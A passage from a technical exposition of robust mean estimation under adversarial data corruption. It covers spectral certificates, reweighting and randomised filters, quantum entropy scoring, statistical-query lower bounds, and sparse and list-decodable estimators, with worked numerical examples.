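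Baik and Silverstein also calculate what happens when one direction has a true variance s greater than 1. If s is at most 1 + √(d/n), here 1.1, the top eigenvalue stays at 1.21 and can't be used to detect the extra variance. If s is larger, the top eigenvalue rises to s + (d/n)·s/(s − 1). These are limits for very large samples, but they are accurate at moderate sizes. In a simulation with 2,000 Gaussian samples in 1,000 dimensions, the predicted top eigenvalue was 4.67 and the observed one was 4.59. The formula assumes independent samples from a single distribution, so it is an approximation for a data set with planted outliers.

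Suppose all 10,000 outliers lie at distance a from the mean in one direction v. By the decomposition above, the variance along v is 0.99 + 0.0099a², and the average shifts by 0.01a.

| Distance of the outliers along v | Shift of the average | Variance along v | Approximate top eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 0 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.24 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
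| 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |

Outliers at distance 100 are easy to detect. Outliers at distance 3 do not affect the top eigenvalue, but they shift the average by only 0.03, less than a third of the sampling error of 0.1. When the outliers are far enough away to shift the average by as much as the sampling error, the top eigenvalue rises to about 2.

Outliers only 3 units from the mean would stand out as too close, since the inliers are all about 100 units away. The adversary can avoid this by adding a different random component perpendicular to v to each outlier, so that each is 100 units from the mean. This leaves the variance along v unchanged.

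An analyst who already knew the direction v could detect even the outliers at distance 3. The variance of a million clean points along one fixed direction has a standard error of about 0.0014, so a value of 1.08 would be more than fifty standard errors too high. Without knowing v, the analyst has to search every direction, and chance produces larger variances in some of the others. With 100 million points, the top eigenvalue of the clean data would be only about 1.02, so the variance of 1.08 would be detectable.

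With C set to 1.21, the bound from *Lecture 4* certifies that the corrupted average is within 0.27 of the clean sample's average when the top eigenvalue is 1.21. In the example with outliers at distance 3, the actual difference is about 0.03, so the bound is loose. When the top eigenvalue is 100, the bound is 1.17 and the actual difference is about 1.

### What the certificate leaves open

The lemma guarantees that the average is accurate, but it does not identify outliers. A data set can pass the test with all 10,000 outliers still in it if they are scattered or close to the mean. The guarantee does not cover other uses of the data, such as estimating how often a rare event occurs.

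A high top eigenvalue also does not prove that the average is wrong. If half of the outliers lie at μ + 100v and half at μ − 100v, the variance along v is about 101, so the test would reject the data set even though the outliers cancel out and the average is still accurate.

The certificate also assumes that the original inliers were stable, which nobody can check from the corrupted data. In the earlier example where an adversary changes every rare large value to 0, the corrupted data set has no variance, so its top eigenvalue is 0. If the large value was 10, the average is still off by 0.1. The lemma for bounded variance allows this, because its √(2Cε) term permits an error of about 0.14 however small the top eigenvalue is. But if the large value was 1,000, the average is off by 10, and the top eigenvalue is still 0. The original inliers then had a variance of about 10,000, so an analyst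 who assumed a variance of at most 1 would trust a badly wrong average.

When a data set fails the test, some large part of it must still pass, because the surviving inliers do. In principle, an algorithm could try every way of deleting 1% of the points and return the average of any subset whose top eigenvalue is low enough. That subset might contain outliers, but the lemma would still guarantee that its average is accurate, provided the inliers are stable under slightly larger deletions. For a million points, however, the number of subsets has more than 24,000 digits. The filter in the University of Washington's *Lecture 5* (2025) avoids this search by using the top eigenvector to reduce the weight of suspicious points, and stops once the top eigenvalue is small enough for the lemma to apply.

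## How does the spectral filter remove outliers, step by step?

In each step, the spectral filter lowers the weights of points far out along the top eigenvector. Some of these points are inliers, which the filter cannot distinguish from outliers, but each step removes more weight from outliers than from inliers.

### The algorithm

The University of Washington's *Filtering from spectral signatures* (2025), a lecture by Jerry Li, presents a version that assumes only a limit on the inliers' variance:

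1. Give each of the n points the weight wᵢ = 1/n.
2. Compute the weighted mean μ(w), which is the sum of wᵢxᵢ divided by the total weight, and the weighted covariance matrix Σ(w), which is the sum of wᵢ(xᵢ − μ(w))(xᵢ − μ(w))ᵀ.
3. If the top eigenvalue of Σ(w) is at most a constant C, stop and return μ(w).
4. Otherwise, find the top eigenvector v and give each point the score τᵢ = (v·(xᵢ − μ(w)))², its squared distance from the mean along v.
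5. Multiply each weight by 1 − τᵢ/τ_max, where τ_max is the highest score of any point that still has weight, and go back to step 2.

The filter either lowers a point's weight or leaves it unchanged. The point with the highest score loses all its weight, a point with half that score loses half its weight, and a point whose projection onto v equals the mean's loses none.

### One round in numbers

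Suppose a data set has 1,000 points. Along the top eigenvector v, 900 inliers follow a standard normal distribution around 0, and 100 outliers are all at 20. The mean along v is 2 and the variance is 36.9, of which 0.9 comes from the spread of the inliers and 36 from the gap between the two groups.

Each outlier has a score of (20 − 2)² = 324. An inlier's score averages 5, because its own variance contributes 1 and the misplaced mean contributes 2² = 4.

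| Group | Points | Average score | Total score | Weight removed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 100 | 324 | 32,400 | 100 |
| Inliers | 900 | 5 | 4,500 | 13.9 |

One round removes all the outliers and about 1.5% of the inliers' weight. An inlier at 2 loses nothing, one at 0 loses 1.2% and one at −2 loses 4.9%. Because inliers on the side away from the outliers lose more, the new mean is about 0.013 rather than exactly 0. The variance along v drops to about 0.9, so the filter either stops or moves on to another direction.

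Outliers take longer to remove when their distances differ. If one of the 100 outliers is at 200, τ_max rises to about 39,000, and the other 99, at 20, lose less than 1% of their weight in that round. The filter removes them in the next round.

### Why the outliers lose more

The proof's invariant is that the inliers have lost no more total weight than the outliers since the start. Both losses are zero at first, so we only need to show that no round takes more weight from the inliers than from the outliers.

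In one round, point i loses weight wᵢτᵢ/τ_max. Since τ_max is the same for every point, whichever group has the larger sum of wᵢτᵢ, inliers or outliers, loses more weight. Over the whole data set, this sum is vᵀΣ(w)v, the top eigenvalue Λ. The outliers therefore lose more weight than the inliers whenever the inliers' part of the sum is below Λ/2.

Let μ_g be the average of the n original inliers, before the adversary touched them. The lecture assumes that their variance around μ_g is at most 2 in every direction. We can then bound the inliers' part as follows:

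- No weight exceeds 1/n and no score is negative. The inliers' part is therefore at most the plain average of (v·(x − μ(w)))² over all n original inliers, including those the adversary deleted.
- That average equals the inliers' variance around μ_g along v, which is at most 2, plus the squared distance between μ_g and μ(w) along v.
- The certificate lemma for bounded variance limits this distance. The adversary has replaced a fraction ε of the points, and by the invariant the filter has taken at most another ε from the inliers, so the lemma applies with 2ε in place of ε.

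Together these give

inliers' part ≤ 2 + (2√(2ε) + √(2εΛ))² / (1 − 2ε)².

A misplaced mean inflates the inliers' scores, but only by about 2εΛ/(1 − 2ε)² when Λ is large. At 1% corruption, the inflation is 2% of Λ, and the whole right-hand side is below Λ/2 once Λ exceeds about 4.7. At 10% corruption, the inflation is 31% of Λ, and Λ must exceed about 75 for the right-hand side to be below Λ/2. The lecture gives C = 11 as sufficient for corruption up to 10%, but that is too low for this inequality.

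### Error and number of rounds

When the filter stops, Λ is at most C, and the same lemma puts the error at no more than

(2√(2ε) + √(2εC)) / (1 − 2ε).

This error bound has the best possible order, √ε, but its constants are large. With the values of C just given, the bound is about 0.6 at 1% corruption and about 6 at 10%.

The filter must stop because every round reduces at least one weight to zero. After 2εn rounds, at least 2εn points have zero weight. At most εn of them are outliers, so at least εn are inliers, and the inliers have lost a total weight of at least ε. By the invariant, the outliers have lost at least as much, which is all the weight they had. Whenever Λ exceeds C, the inliers' part of the score is below Λ/2. Without outliers, the inliers' part is the whole of Λ, so Λ must be at most C. The filter therefore stops within 2εn + 1 rounds, or 20,001 for a million points with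 1% corruption.

Each round is fast because v can be approximate. Any direction whose variance is at least a fixed fraction of the maximum works, though the constants get somewhat worse. The power method finds such a direction by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the covariance matrix, which turns the vector towards the top eigenvector. This takes on the order of nd log d operations.

The number of rounds can be close to the limit if the outliers lie at very different distances. With outliers at 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on along one line, each round removes the furthest and hardly touches the others. Li avoids this by first discarding extremely distant points. This truncation removes at most εn/10 inliers and leaves no score above the order of d/ε. Each round then removes a total weight of at least order ε/d. Since the filter can remove only about 2ε in total, it finishes in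 order d rounds and, ignoring logarithmic factors, order nd² operations. The saving is large only when n is much bigger than d/ε. For a million points in 10,000 dimensions with 1% corruption, n only equals d/ε, so the saving is not large.

### How much corruption the filter tolerates

The proof above works only if 2εΛ/(1 − 2ε)² is less than Λ/2, which is the same as

4ε² − 8ε + 1 > 0.

This holds for ε below 1 − √3/2, or about 0.134. For larger ε, the bound on the inliers' part exceeds Λ/2 no matter how large Λ is, so the invariant may fail.

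Two groups showed in 2020 that substantial improvement is possible, which the later lecture still treats as an open question. *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) proves that the same filter works for every ε below one half, the limit for any estimator. It changes only the stopping threshold and the analysis.

Their improvement comes from measuring the misplaced mean's effect directly, without the certificate lemma. Once the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, let p be the inliers' share, which starts at 1 − ε. If ε is below one half, removing at least as much weight from the outliers as from the inliers cannot reduce this share, so p stays at or above 1 − ε.

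If the two groups' means are a distance g apart along v, the gap contributes p(1 − p)g² to Λ. The inliers' scores contain p(1 − p)²g² of this contribution. That is a fraction 1 − p of it, and 1 − p is at most ε. In the worked round, the gap contributes 36 to the variance, and 3.6 of this is in the inliers' scores. The misplaced mean therefore adds at most εΛ to the inliers' scores, whereas the lecture's proof allows for more than 2εΛ.

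The rest of the inliers' part is their own spread. If the surviving inliers have variance at most σ² in every direction, reweighting can raise this to at most σ²(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε). The inliers' part is then below Λ/2 whenever

Λ > 2σ²(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)²,

and Zhu and colleagues use this value as the stopping threshold. At that point the outliers can pull the mean by at most σ√(2ε)/(1 − 2ε), and the weight lost from inliers can shift it by at most σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)). The table adds these two bounds for σ = 1. Its last column gives the order of the error that no estimator can avoid.

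| ε | Stopping threshold | Bound on the filter's error | Unavoidable order, √(ε/(1 − 2ε)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| 30% | 8.8 | 2.8 | 0.87 |
| 40% | 30 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| 49% | 2,550 | 54 | 4.9 |

A breakdown point of one half therefore guarantees only that the error is finite when ε is below one half. As ε approaches one half, the filter's error bound grows like 1/(1 − 2ε), while the unavoidable error grows like the square root of 1/(1 − 2ε). *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* closed this gap in 2024 with a polynomial-time algorithm based on polynomial optimisation, a much heavier technique than filtering.

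Gaussian inliers allow a far smaller error when the corrupted fraction ε is near one half. According to *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, the contamination part of the best possible error grows only like √log(1/(1 − 2ε)). The sampling part scales as if there were n(1 − 2ε) points, so a million points with 49% corruption give about the same sampling error as 20,000 clean ones.

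The filter must start with equal weights. Zhu and colleagues also studied the optimisation problem of choosing weights that make the top eigenvalue small. When ε is one third or more, this problem has local minima arbitrarily far from the best solution. If the starting weights are badly chosen, the filter can fail at much lower levels of corruption, because the invariant may not hold initially.

The other proof from 2020 treats the filter as a case of multiplicative weights, a standard method for making repeated decisions. The method starts with equal weights on a set of options and lowers each option's weight in proportion to its loss. Its average loss is guaranteed to be nearly as low as that of any fixed set of weights. Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*, use the scores as losses, so the filter's loss in each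 round is the top eigenvalue. Weights spread evenly over the inliers have a low loss, so the top eigenvalue must be low in at least one round. Their algorithm returns the mean from the round where it is lowest. Their version caps each point's share of the weight at 1/((1 − ε)n). A variant reaches the breakdown point of one half, though with a larger error near that point than Zhu and colleagues' filter.

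### Counting only the extreme scores

The stopping threshold in the table never falls below 2σ², even for tiny ε. When the variance along v is less than twice the variance from the inliers alone, inliers account for most of the total score, and the plain filter may remove more weight from them than from the outliers.

Suppose that 99% of the points are standard normal along v and 1% are outliers at 5. The variance is 1.24, and the inliers' scores contribute 0.99 of it. A plain round would remove all the outliers but also about 4% of the inliers' weight, so the invariant fails. Stopping at a variance of 2 guarantees an error of order √ε, but an error of order ε√log(1/ε) is achievable when the inliers are Gaussian with known covariance. To reach the smaller error, the filter must ignore the middle of the data, where the inliers are.

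A filter can choose which points to delete by comparing the data with the tails of a Gaussian. The filter in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) finds a direction with too much variance, looks for a distance beyond which there are more points than the inliers' tails allow, and deletes every point beyond it. Diakonikolas and Kane analyse a rule of this type for Gaussian inliers. They assume that in every direction, at most a fraction e^(−t²/2) of the inliers lie further than 2t + 2 from the true mean. Their filter searches for a t at which more than a fraction 4e^(−t²/2) of the data lie beyond that distance, with a small allowance for the error in the current mean. Fewer than a third of the points it deletes can be inliers.

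Such a t must exist whenever the variance is high enough. Otherwise, the outliers' tails would be nearly as thin as a Gaussian's, and a fraction ε of points distributed that way can add only about ε log(1/ε) to the variance.

The constants in this rule are loose, which favors the adversary. A clump of 1% of the data exceeds 4e^(−t²/2) only when t is at least 3.5, which puts the clump about nine standard deviations from the mean. The rule would leave the outliers at 5 standard deviations in place, although a Gaussian would put about one point in a million that far out. Diakonikolas and colleagues ran into this problem when a direct implementation of the original 2016 algorithm often removed no outliers in realistic tests, and they had to tune the threshold empirically.

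The universal filter in Diakonikolas and Kane's survey requires stability but no formula for the tails. It computes the same scores as before, keeps the highest ε fraction, and sets the rest to zero. In the example with outliers at 5, nearly all the points with nonzero scores are outliers.

The proof compares how much inliers and outliers can contribute to these top scores. Suppose the inliers are (ε, δ)-stable and the variance along v is 1 + λ, with λ above 8δ²/ε. The outliers' scores then contribute at least 2λ/3 to the variance, which is more than 5δ²/ε. Since outliers make up at most an ε fraction of the data, the top scores add up to at least as much as the outliers' scores. The inliers among the top scores contribute only about 2δ²/ε, because stability keeps the inliers' variance within δ²/ε of 1 both with and without those points. Inliers therefore contribute less than half of the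 total, as the invariant requires.

For Gaussian inliers and 1% corruption, δ is about 0.027, so the filter can continue until the variance falls to about 1.6. Its final error is then of order δ. Iakovidis and Pensia use the same cutoff in their 2026 algorithm for estimating means with few non-zero coordinates.

### Removing points at random

A randomised filter can use any of these scores. It deletes each point with probability τᵢ/τ_max instead of removing that fraction of the point's weight. On average it deletes at least as many outliers as inliers, but in any one round it can delete more inliers than outliers, so the invariant is no longer guaranteed to hold.

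Diakonikolas and Kane account for unlucky deletions by tracking the number of original inliers missing from the data plus the number of outliers still in it. This sum starts at 2εn because the adversary has deleted εn inliers and added εn outliers. Deleting an inlier raises it by one, and deleting an outlier lowers it by one. Its expected change in each round is zero or negative, so it is a supermartingale.

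A gambler who starts with $2, never borrows and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a one-in-three chance of ever holding $6. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching $6 and expect to leave with more than $2, which such games don't allow. By the same reasoning, the count stays below 6εn throughout with probability at least two thirds. In that case, the filter removes at most a 6ε fraction of the inliers, and the certificate lemma applies if the inliers are stable under deletions of that size.

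The argument does not require the deletions to be independent, so the simplest method is to draw one random number between 0 and τ_max and delete every point whose score is at least that high. In the worked round with 100 outliers at 20, this always deletes all the outliers. More than nine times in ten it deletes no inliers, because the random number is higher than any inlier's score. But about once in eighty rounds the number is below 4, and the filter then deletes around half of the inliers or more. On average, it still deletes 13.9 inliers per round. Deciding separately for each point gives the same average with far less variation, usually deleting between 10 and 18 inliers. It also makes the overall chance of failure exponentially small in εn.

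Reweighting has no chance of failure, but Diakonikolas and Kane report that it tends to be slower in practice, because it may remove only one point completely in each round, while the randomised versions often delete many. On real data sets with planted outliers, randomised filters typically finished in a handful of rounds. They also see a possible advantage in the variability of a single random threshold, because the count cannot rise on average, so any chance of an unusually bad result comes with a chance of an unusually good one. But an analyst can't always tell which has occurred, so this is a weak reason to prefer a single random threshold where a failure would be serious.

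### Outliers in many directions

All of these filters examine one direction per round, so an adversary can exploit them by spreading the outliers over many perpendicular directions. In a dataset of a million points in 10,000 dimensions with 1% corruption, the adversary controls 10,000 outliers. If the inliers have variance 1 but need not be Gaussian, truncation has to keep points up to about √(d/ε) = 1,000 units from the mean. The adversary can divide the outliers into 1,000 groups of ten and place each group about 1,000 units from the mean along its own axis, varying the distances enough to give each axis a different variance.

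Each group adds about 10 to the variance along its axis, well above the stopping threshold of 2.1, and together the groups shift the average by about 0.3. In each round, the top eigenvector lies close to the axis of the group with the largest variance. The other groups lie close to the mean along that axis, so their scores are near zero and they keep nearly all their weight. The filter removes ten outliers and then moves on to the next group. The whole process takes about 1,000 rounds.

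If the inliers are Gaussian, pruning at about 100 units limits the adversary to only ten groups, because each group then needs 1,000 outliers to add 10 to the variance. Li notes that in the general case, no preprocessing can prevent the number of rounds from growing as a power of the dimension. Quantum entropy scoring avoids this growth by scoring each point on many high-variance directions at once.

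## How accurate and how fast can an efficient estimator be?

A data set of n points in d dimensions contains nd numbers, so an algorithm that reads all of them takes at least about nd operations. The basic filter can take about nd² operations when the outliers lie in many perpendicular directions. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) gives an algorithm that takes about nd operations, up to logarithmic factors.

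### Scoring many directions at once

If the variance along any eigenvector is far above what the inliers can produce, outliers must be responsible, whether or not it is the top eigenvector. Quantum entropy scoring (QUE) therefore uses all the eigenvectors. With Σ the covariance matrix of the data, x̄ their average and α a number of at least zero, the score of point i is

τᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄)ᵀU(xᵢ − x̄), where U = exp(αΣ) / tr exp(αΣ).

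The matrix exponential exp(αΣ) has the same eigenvectors as Σ, but each eigenvalue λ becomes e^(αλ). Dividing by the trace, which is the sum of these eigenvalues, makes them add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the point's squared distances from x̄ along the eigenvectors, with the largest weights on high-variance directions. When α is 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared distance from x̄ divided by d. As α grows, the score approaches the basic filter's, which uses only the top eigenvector. The name comes from the von Neumann entropy of quantum physics, which here measures how evenly U spreads its weight over directions. U is the matrix that maximises this entropy plus α times the weighted average variance.

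In the earlier example with 1,000 groups of ten outliers, the variance is about 11 along the groups' 1,000 axes and 1 along the other 9,000. With α = 1, the 1,000 axes share more than 99.9% of the weight, or about 0.001 each. An outlier is about 1,000 units out, so it scores about 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000, while an inlier scores about 1 on average. One round can therefore remove outliers that the basic filter would need 1,000 rounds to remove.

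A fixed α would not always work this well, because the adversary could make a few variances so large that they take nearly all the weight. Dong and colleagues' algorithm therefore works in stages. If the top eigenvalue is Λ at the start of a stage, it sets α to 1/Λ and replaces Σ in the formula with the sum of the covariance matrices from all the rounds so far in that stage. Directions whose variance stays high gain weight from round to round. In each round, the algorithm lowers the weights of high-scoring points unless the weighted average variance is already below Λ/3. After T rounds, the top eigenvalue is at most

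(2/3 + log d / T) · Λ,

so 20 log d rounds bring it below three quarters of Λ. That is 184 rounds in 10,000 dimensions, though the constant is loose. The number of stages is also of order log d, which makes the total of order log² d.

Computing U exactly would be too slow, so the algorithm uses random projections and a truncated power series to approximate every score to within 1%. It takes about nd operations in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. The fastest earlier algorithms took about nd² or nd/ε⁶, whichever was smaller, and 1/ε⁶ is a trillion when 1% of the data is corrupted.

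### Searching over all the weights

Other algorithms search over weightings of the data in which the weights add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/((1 − ε)n). One such weighting, w*, spreads the weight evenly over the surviving inliers, and its weighted covariance has a low top eigenvalue. By the certificate lemma, any other permitted weighting with a low top eigenvalue would also work. However, the weighted mean changes with the weights, so the variance is not a convex function of them and standard convex optimisation does not apply directly.

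The convex programming method that Diakonikolas and Kane describe holds the mean fixed during each step. Suppose the current weights w give a variance of 1 + λ along v, well above the stopping level. Like the filter, the method scores each point by its squared distance from the current weighted mean along v. Let L be the average score as a function of the weights, with the scores held fixed, so that L is linear. At w, L equals 1 + λ. At w*, it is at most 1 plus terms of order δ²/ε and ελ, which is less than 1 + λ. The weights at which L equals a chosen value between that bound and 1 + λ form a hyperplane that separates w from w*.

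The ellipsoid algorithm can find good weights from such hyperplanes alone. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains w*, tests the weights at its centre, cuts away the half that cannot contain w*, and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. The method needs no assumption beyond stability and takes polynomial time. But the ellipsoid has one dimension for each data point, so for a million points, describing it takes a matrix with a trillion entries.

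Gradient descent needs much less memory. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020) minimises the top eigenvalue directly. The eigenvalue's derivative with respect to a point's weight is the filter's score for that point, minus a constant shared by all points. Each step lowers the weights in proportion to the scores and then moves to the nearest permitted weighting.

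On a non-convex problem, gradient descent can get stuck far from the best solution at a stationary point, where no small change helps. Cheng and colleagues prove that here, for small ε, every approximate stationary point is good enough, with an error of order ε√log(1/ε) for Gaussian inliers. Their bound on the number of steps is weak. Ignoring logarithms, it is n²d⁴, or nd³/ε for a smoothed version of the objective. For a million points in 10,000 dimensions with 1% corruption, these come to 10²⁸ and 10²⁰ steps.

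Oliveira and colleagues analyse four reweighting methods that compute one top eigenvector per step. In three of them, the error from stopping after T steps falls as T^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps. The fourth improves this to T^(−1/2), but each step requires solving a quadratic program with an n × n matrix. The proofs require the trimmed share of the data to be below one third, and the methods showed the same threshold in simulations.

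These searches need an upper bound on ε. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions: An Outlier-Fraction Agnostic and Efficient Algorithm* (Deshmukh, Liu and Veeravalli) removes this requirement by fixing a limit on the top eigenvalue and looking for the smallest total weight whose removal meets it. The method still needs σ², the bound on the inliers' variance. It tolerates corruption up to 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%, and one version runs in nearly linear time.

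### Halving the dimension

The algorithm that Lai and colleagues published in 2016 doesn't search for weights. If an analyst knew the direction in which the outliers had shifted the average, the median along that direction would correct it. The top eigenvector can be the wrong direction, because an adversary can place a tenth of the outliers symmetrically on both sides of the mean along some other axis. But the d/2 eigenvectors with the largest variances must, between them, capture nearly all of the shift. For Gaussian inliers with variance 1, the algorithm works as follows:

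1. Discard the points further than order √d from the coordinate-wise median.
2. Divide the space into two halves, one spanned by the d/2 eigenvectors with the largest variances and the other by the rest.
3. In the low-variance half, accept the plain average.
4. Return to step 1 within the high-variance half. When one dimension remains, take the median.

After step 1, the outliers' squared distances from the mean are at most of order d, so they add at most order εd to the total variance over all directions. If they added λ to the variance in some direction in the low half, the excess variance along every eigenvector in the high half would be at least λ, for a total of at least λd/2. So λ is at most of order ε, and by the certificate lemma the error of the average in the low half is at most of order √(ελ), and therefore of order ε.

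The algorithm needs log₂ d levels, or about 14 in 10,000 dimensions, no matter how the adversary arranges the outliers. The errors from different levels are perpendicular, so their squares add, and the total error is of order ε√log d. This analysis assumes that the adversary can only add points.

### What accuracy costs

The table compares the best possible error under strong contamination with the error that efficient algorithms guarantee, up to constant factors. The sample sizes are for the efficient algorithms and omit constant and logarithmic factors. Most entries come from Diakonikolas and Kane's survey, and the efficient rate for unknown covariance comes from Oliveira and colleagues.

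| Inliers | Best possible error | Efficient algorithms | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, identity covariance | ε | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² |
| Sub-Gaussian, identity covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² |
| Bounded k-th moment, identity covariance | ε^(1−1/k) | ε^(1−1/k) | d/ε^(2−2/k) |
| Bounded k-th moment, unknown covariance | ε^(1−1/k) | √ε | d/ε |
| Bounded covariance | √ε | √ε | d/ε |

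Efficient algorithms match the best possible order of error in three of the five rows. For Gaussian inliers, they fall short by a small factor, √log(1/ε), which is 2.1 at 1% corruption and 3.7 at one in a million. The gap can be larger when the covariance is unknown. For k = 4 and 1% corruption, the best possible error is 0.03, and efficient algorithms reach 0.10.

### The gap for Gaussian inliers

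A method that checks only the covariance cannot close the first gap. In the earlier example, where an adversary replaced extreme inliers with outliers, the average moved but the variance stayed at 1. The change does show up in the third moment, which is zero for a Gaussian and about 0.16 in that example.

An algorithm could also check third moments, but the adversary can match those and some higher ones if it settles for a slightly smaller shift. The number of moments it can match grows as ε shrinks. Checking them all takes a lot of computation, because there are about d^m moments of order m, or 10¹² of order three in 10,000 dimensions.

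Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, turned this idea into a lower bound for statistical-query (SQ) algorithms. An SQ algorithm submits a bounded function f and receives the average of f over the distribution, with an error that an adversary may choose, up to some tolerance t. It has no access to individual data points. An algorithm that does have samples can answer such a query by averaging f over about 1/t² of them. The filter and other spectral methods fit the SQ model, as do most standard techniques in statistics and machine learning.

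The proof uses data that are non-Gaussian along one unknown direction v and exactly Gaussian in every perpendicular direction. Along v, the first m moments match those of a standard Gaussian, even though the inliers' mean is not zero. The projection of the data onto a random direction is almost exactly Gaussian. A high-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, and a query reveals almost nothing about which of them is v unless its tolerance is below about d^(−m), up to a constant in the exponent.

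To reach an error of order ε, a statistical query (SQ) algorithm needs time at least d raised to a power of order log^(1/4)(1/ε). Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart also give an algorithm that reaches this error by filtering on higher moments, in time d raised to a power of order √log(1/ε). Neither running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε, because the exponent of d grows as ε shrinks.

The lower bound does not depend on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP, or on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time), which AI systems refuted in October 2026. But it covers only SQ algorithms, and some efficient algorithms, such as Gaussian elimination, are not SQ algorithms. Gaussian elimination can learn a parity function from noiseless examples, which no efficient SQ algorithm can do. The bound is also of little use for any particular ε, because the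 proof does not give useful constants and log^(1/4)(1/ε) rises only from 1.5 to 2.1 as ε falls from 1% to one in a billion.

The bound does not apply to Huber contamination either, because an adversary who cannot delete inliers cannot lower their variance to offset the variance that outliers add. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) gives an algorithm with error of order ε that uses about d/ε² samples and runs in nearly linear time. The best possible error has the same order in both models, so the power to delete points matters here mainly because it makes the computation harder.

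### When the covariance is unknown

In the earlier table, outliers 10 units from the mean shifted the average by 0.1 and raised the variance to about 2. A variance that high is clear evidence of outliers if the inliers have variance 1 in every direction, but it is no evidence if they might have variance 2 in some directions.

Higher moments would again help. One percent of the points at distance 10 adds 100 to the average fourth power of the deviation, which is only 12 for a Gaussian with variance 2. But the analyst has to find the direction first, and no known algorithm quickly finds the direction with the largest fourth moment on arbitrary data.

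Hopkins and Li (2019), in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, give evidence that this obstacle is real. Current methods for using higher moments certify that no direction has too large a moment. They show that extending such certificates to all inliers with bounded moments would refute the small-set expansion hypothesis, unless P = NP. Under this hypothesis, it is NP-hard to decide whether a graph has some small group of nodes with few links to the rest or whether every small group has nearly all its links going outside.

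This result rules out one approach, but another algorithm might still succeed. Hopkins and Li's second result covers every efficient algorithm, but it concerns inliers that satisfy only resilience, the weaker condition on subset means, and it assumes a less-tested variant of the hypothesis. The October refutation gave a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT rather than a polynomial one, so it does not settle either hypothesis.

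An SQ bound could not replace this evidence, because the SQ model does not count the time spent processing the answers to queries. Hopkins and Li point out that for bounded moments, a polynomial number of queries already provides enough information for the best possible error. The known ways of processing the answers take exponential time.

Estimation is easier for some inlier distributions. According to Oliveira and colleagues, sum-of-squares methods, which use polynomial optimisation, reach an error of order ε^(1−1/k) when the moment bound has a suitable algebraic proof. Hopkins and Li list distributions with independent coordinates among the examples. However, the required sample size grows like d to a power of order k.

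An analyst can also estimate the covariance first. Known efficient methods need about d² samples to do this, which is 100 million when d is 10,000. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart prove a nearly matching statistical query (SQ) lower bound. For Gaussian inliers, Lai and colleagues use about d²/ε² samples to improve their error from √ε to ε^(3/4), ignoring a factor of √log d. This improvement requires ε to be below order 1/log d.

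### Sparse means

If at most k coordinates of the mean are non-zero, far fewer samples can be enough. For Gaussian inliers, an estimator with unlimited computing time needs about k log d/ε² samples, and known efficient estimators need about k² log d/ε². With k = 20, d = 10,000 and 1% corruption, that is about 2 million and 37 million samples, compared with 100 million for an estimator that ignores sparsity. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart prove that SQ algorithms cannot improve much on the k² dependence unless their running time grows faster than any polynomial, even under Huber contamination. Without corruption, the smaller sample size is enough for a fast method that averages the samples and keeps only the largest coordinates.

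A sparse filter needs to check only sparse directions, but finding the sparse direction with the most variance is NP-hard. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier-Robust High-Dimensional Sparse Estimation via Iterative Filtering*, check the entries of the covariance matrix instead. They subtract the identity matrix and select the 4k² largest entries of the result. If the combined size of these entries is small enough, no sparse direction can have much excess variance, and the k largest coordinates of the average give an accurate estimate. Otherwise, the selected entries define a quadratic score that is unusually large for outliers. For Gaussian inliers, the error is of order ε√log(1/ε).

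For broader classes of inliers, earlier methods solved a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices, which takes about d⁴ operations with existing solvers. Iakovidis and Pensia reduced this to about d² in September 2026. In 10,000 dimensions, d⁴ is 10¹⁶ and d² is 10⁸. Their algorithm builds a network of coordinates, linking two whenever their covariance is large. A sparse direction with high variance must then show up in a small neighbourhood of the network, so the algorithm searches neighbourhoods one at a time. The running time also has a factor of k^(O(log k)), which limits the benefit to very sparse means. A variant that finds the large covariances without computing all d² of them takes less than d² time but needs more samples.

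### When most of the data are corrupted

If 90% of the data are corrupted, the adversary can build nine false clusters that look exactly like the inliers. No algorithm can tell which of the ten clusters is real, but a list-decodable estimator can return a list of candidates with at least one near the true mean.

A longer list can make the best candidate more accurate. For Gaussian inliers with identity covariance, *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that some list contains a candidate within r of the mean and has at most

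L = exp(O(log²(1/(1 − ε)) / r²))

members. Halving r multiplies the exponent by four. If the hidden constant were 1, then with 90% corruption, a distance of 1 would take about 200 candidates and a distance of ½ would take 1.6 billion. The algorithm that finds the list needs time and samples of order d^(O(log L)), plus a term that is doubly exponential in log L, so high accuracy is out of reach in practice.

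### Weaker adversaries

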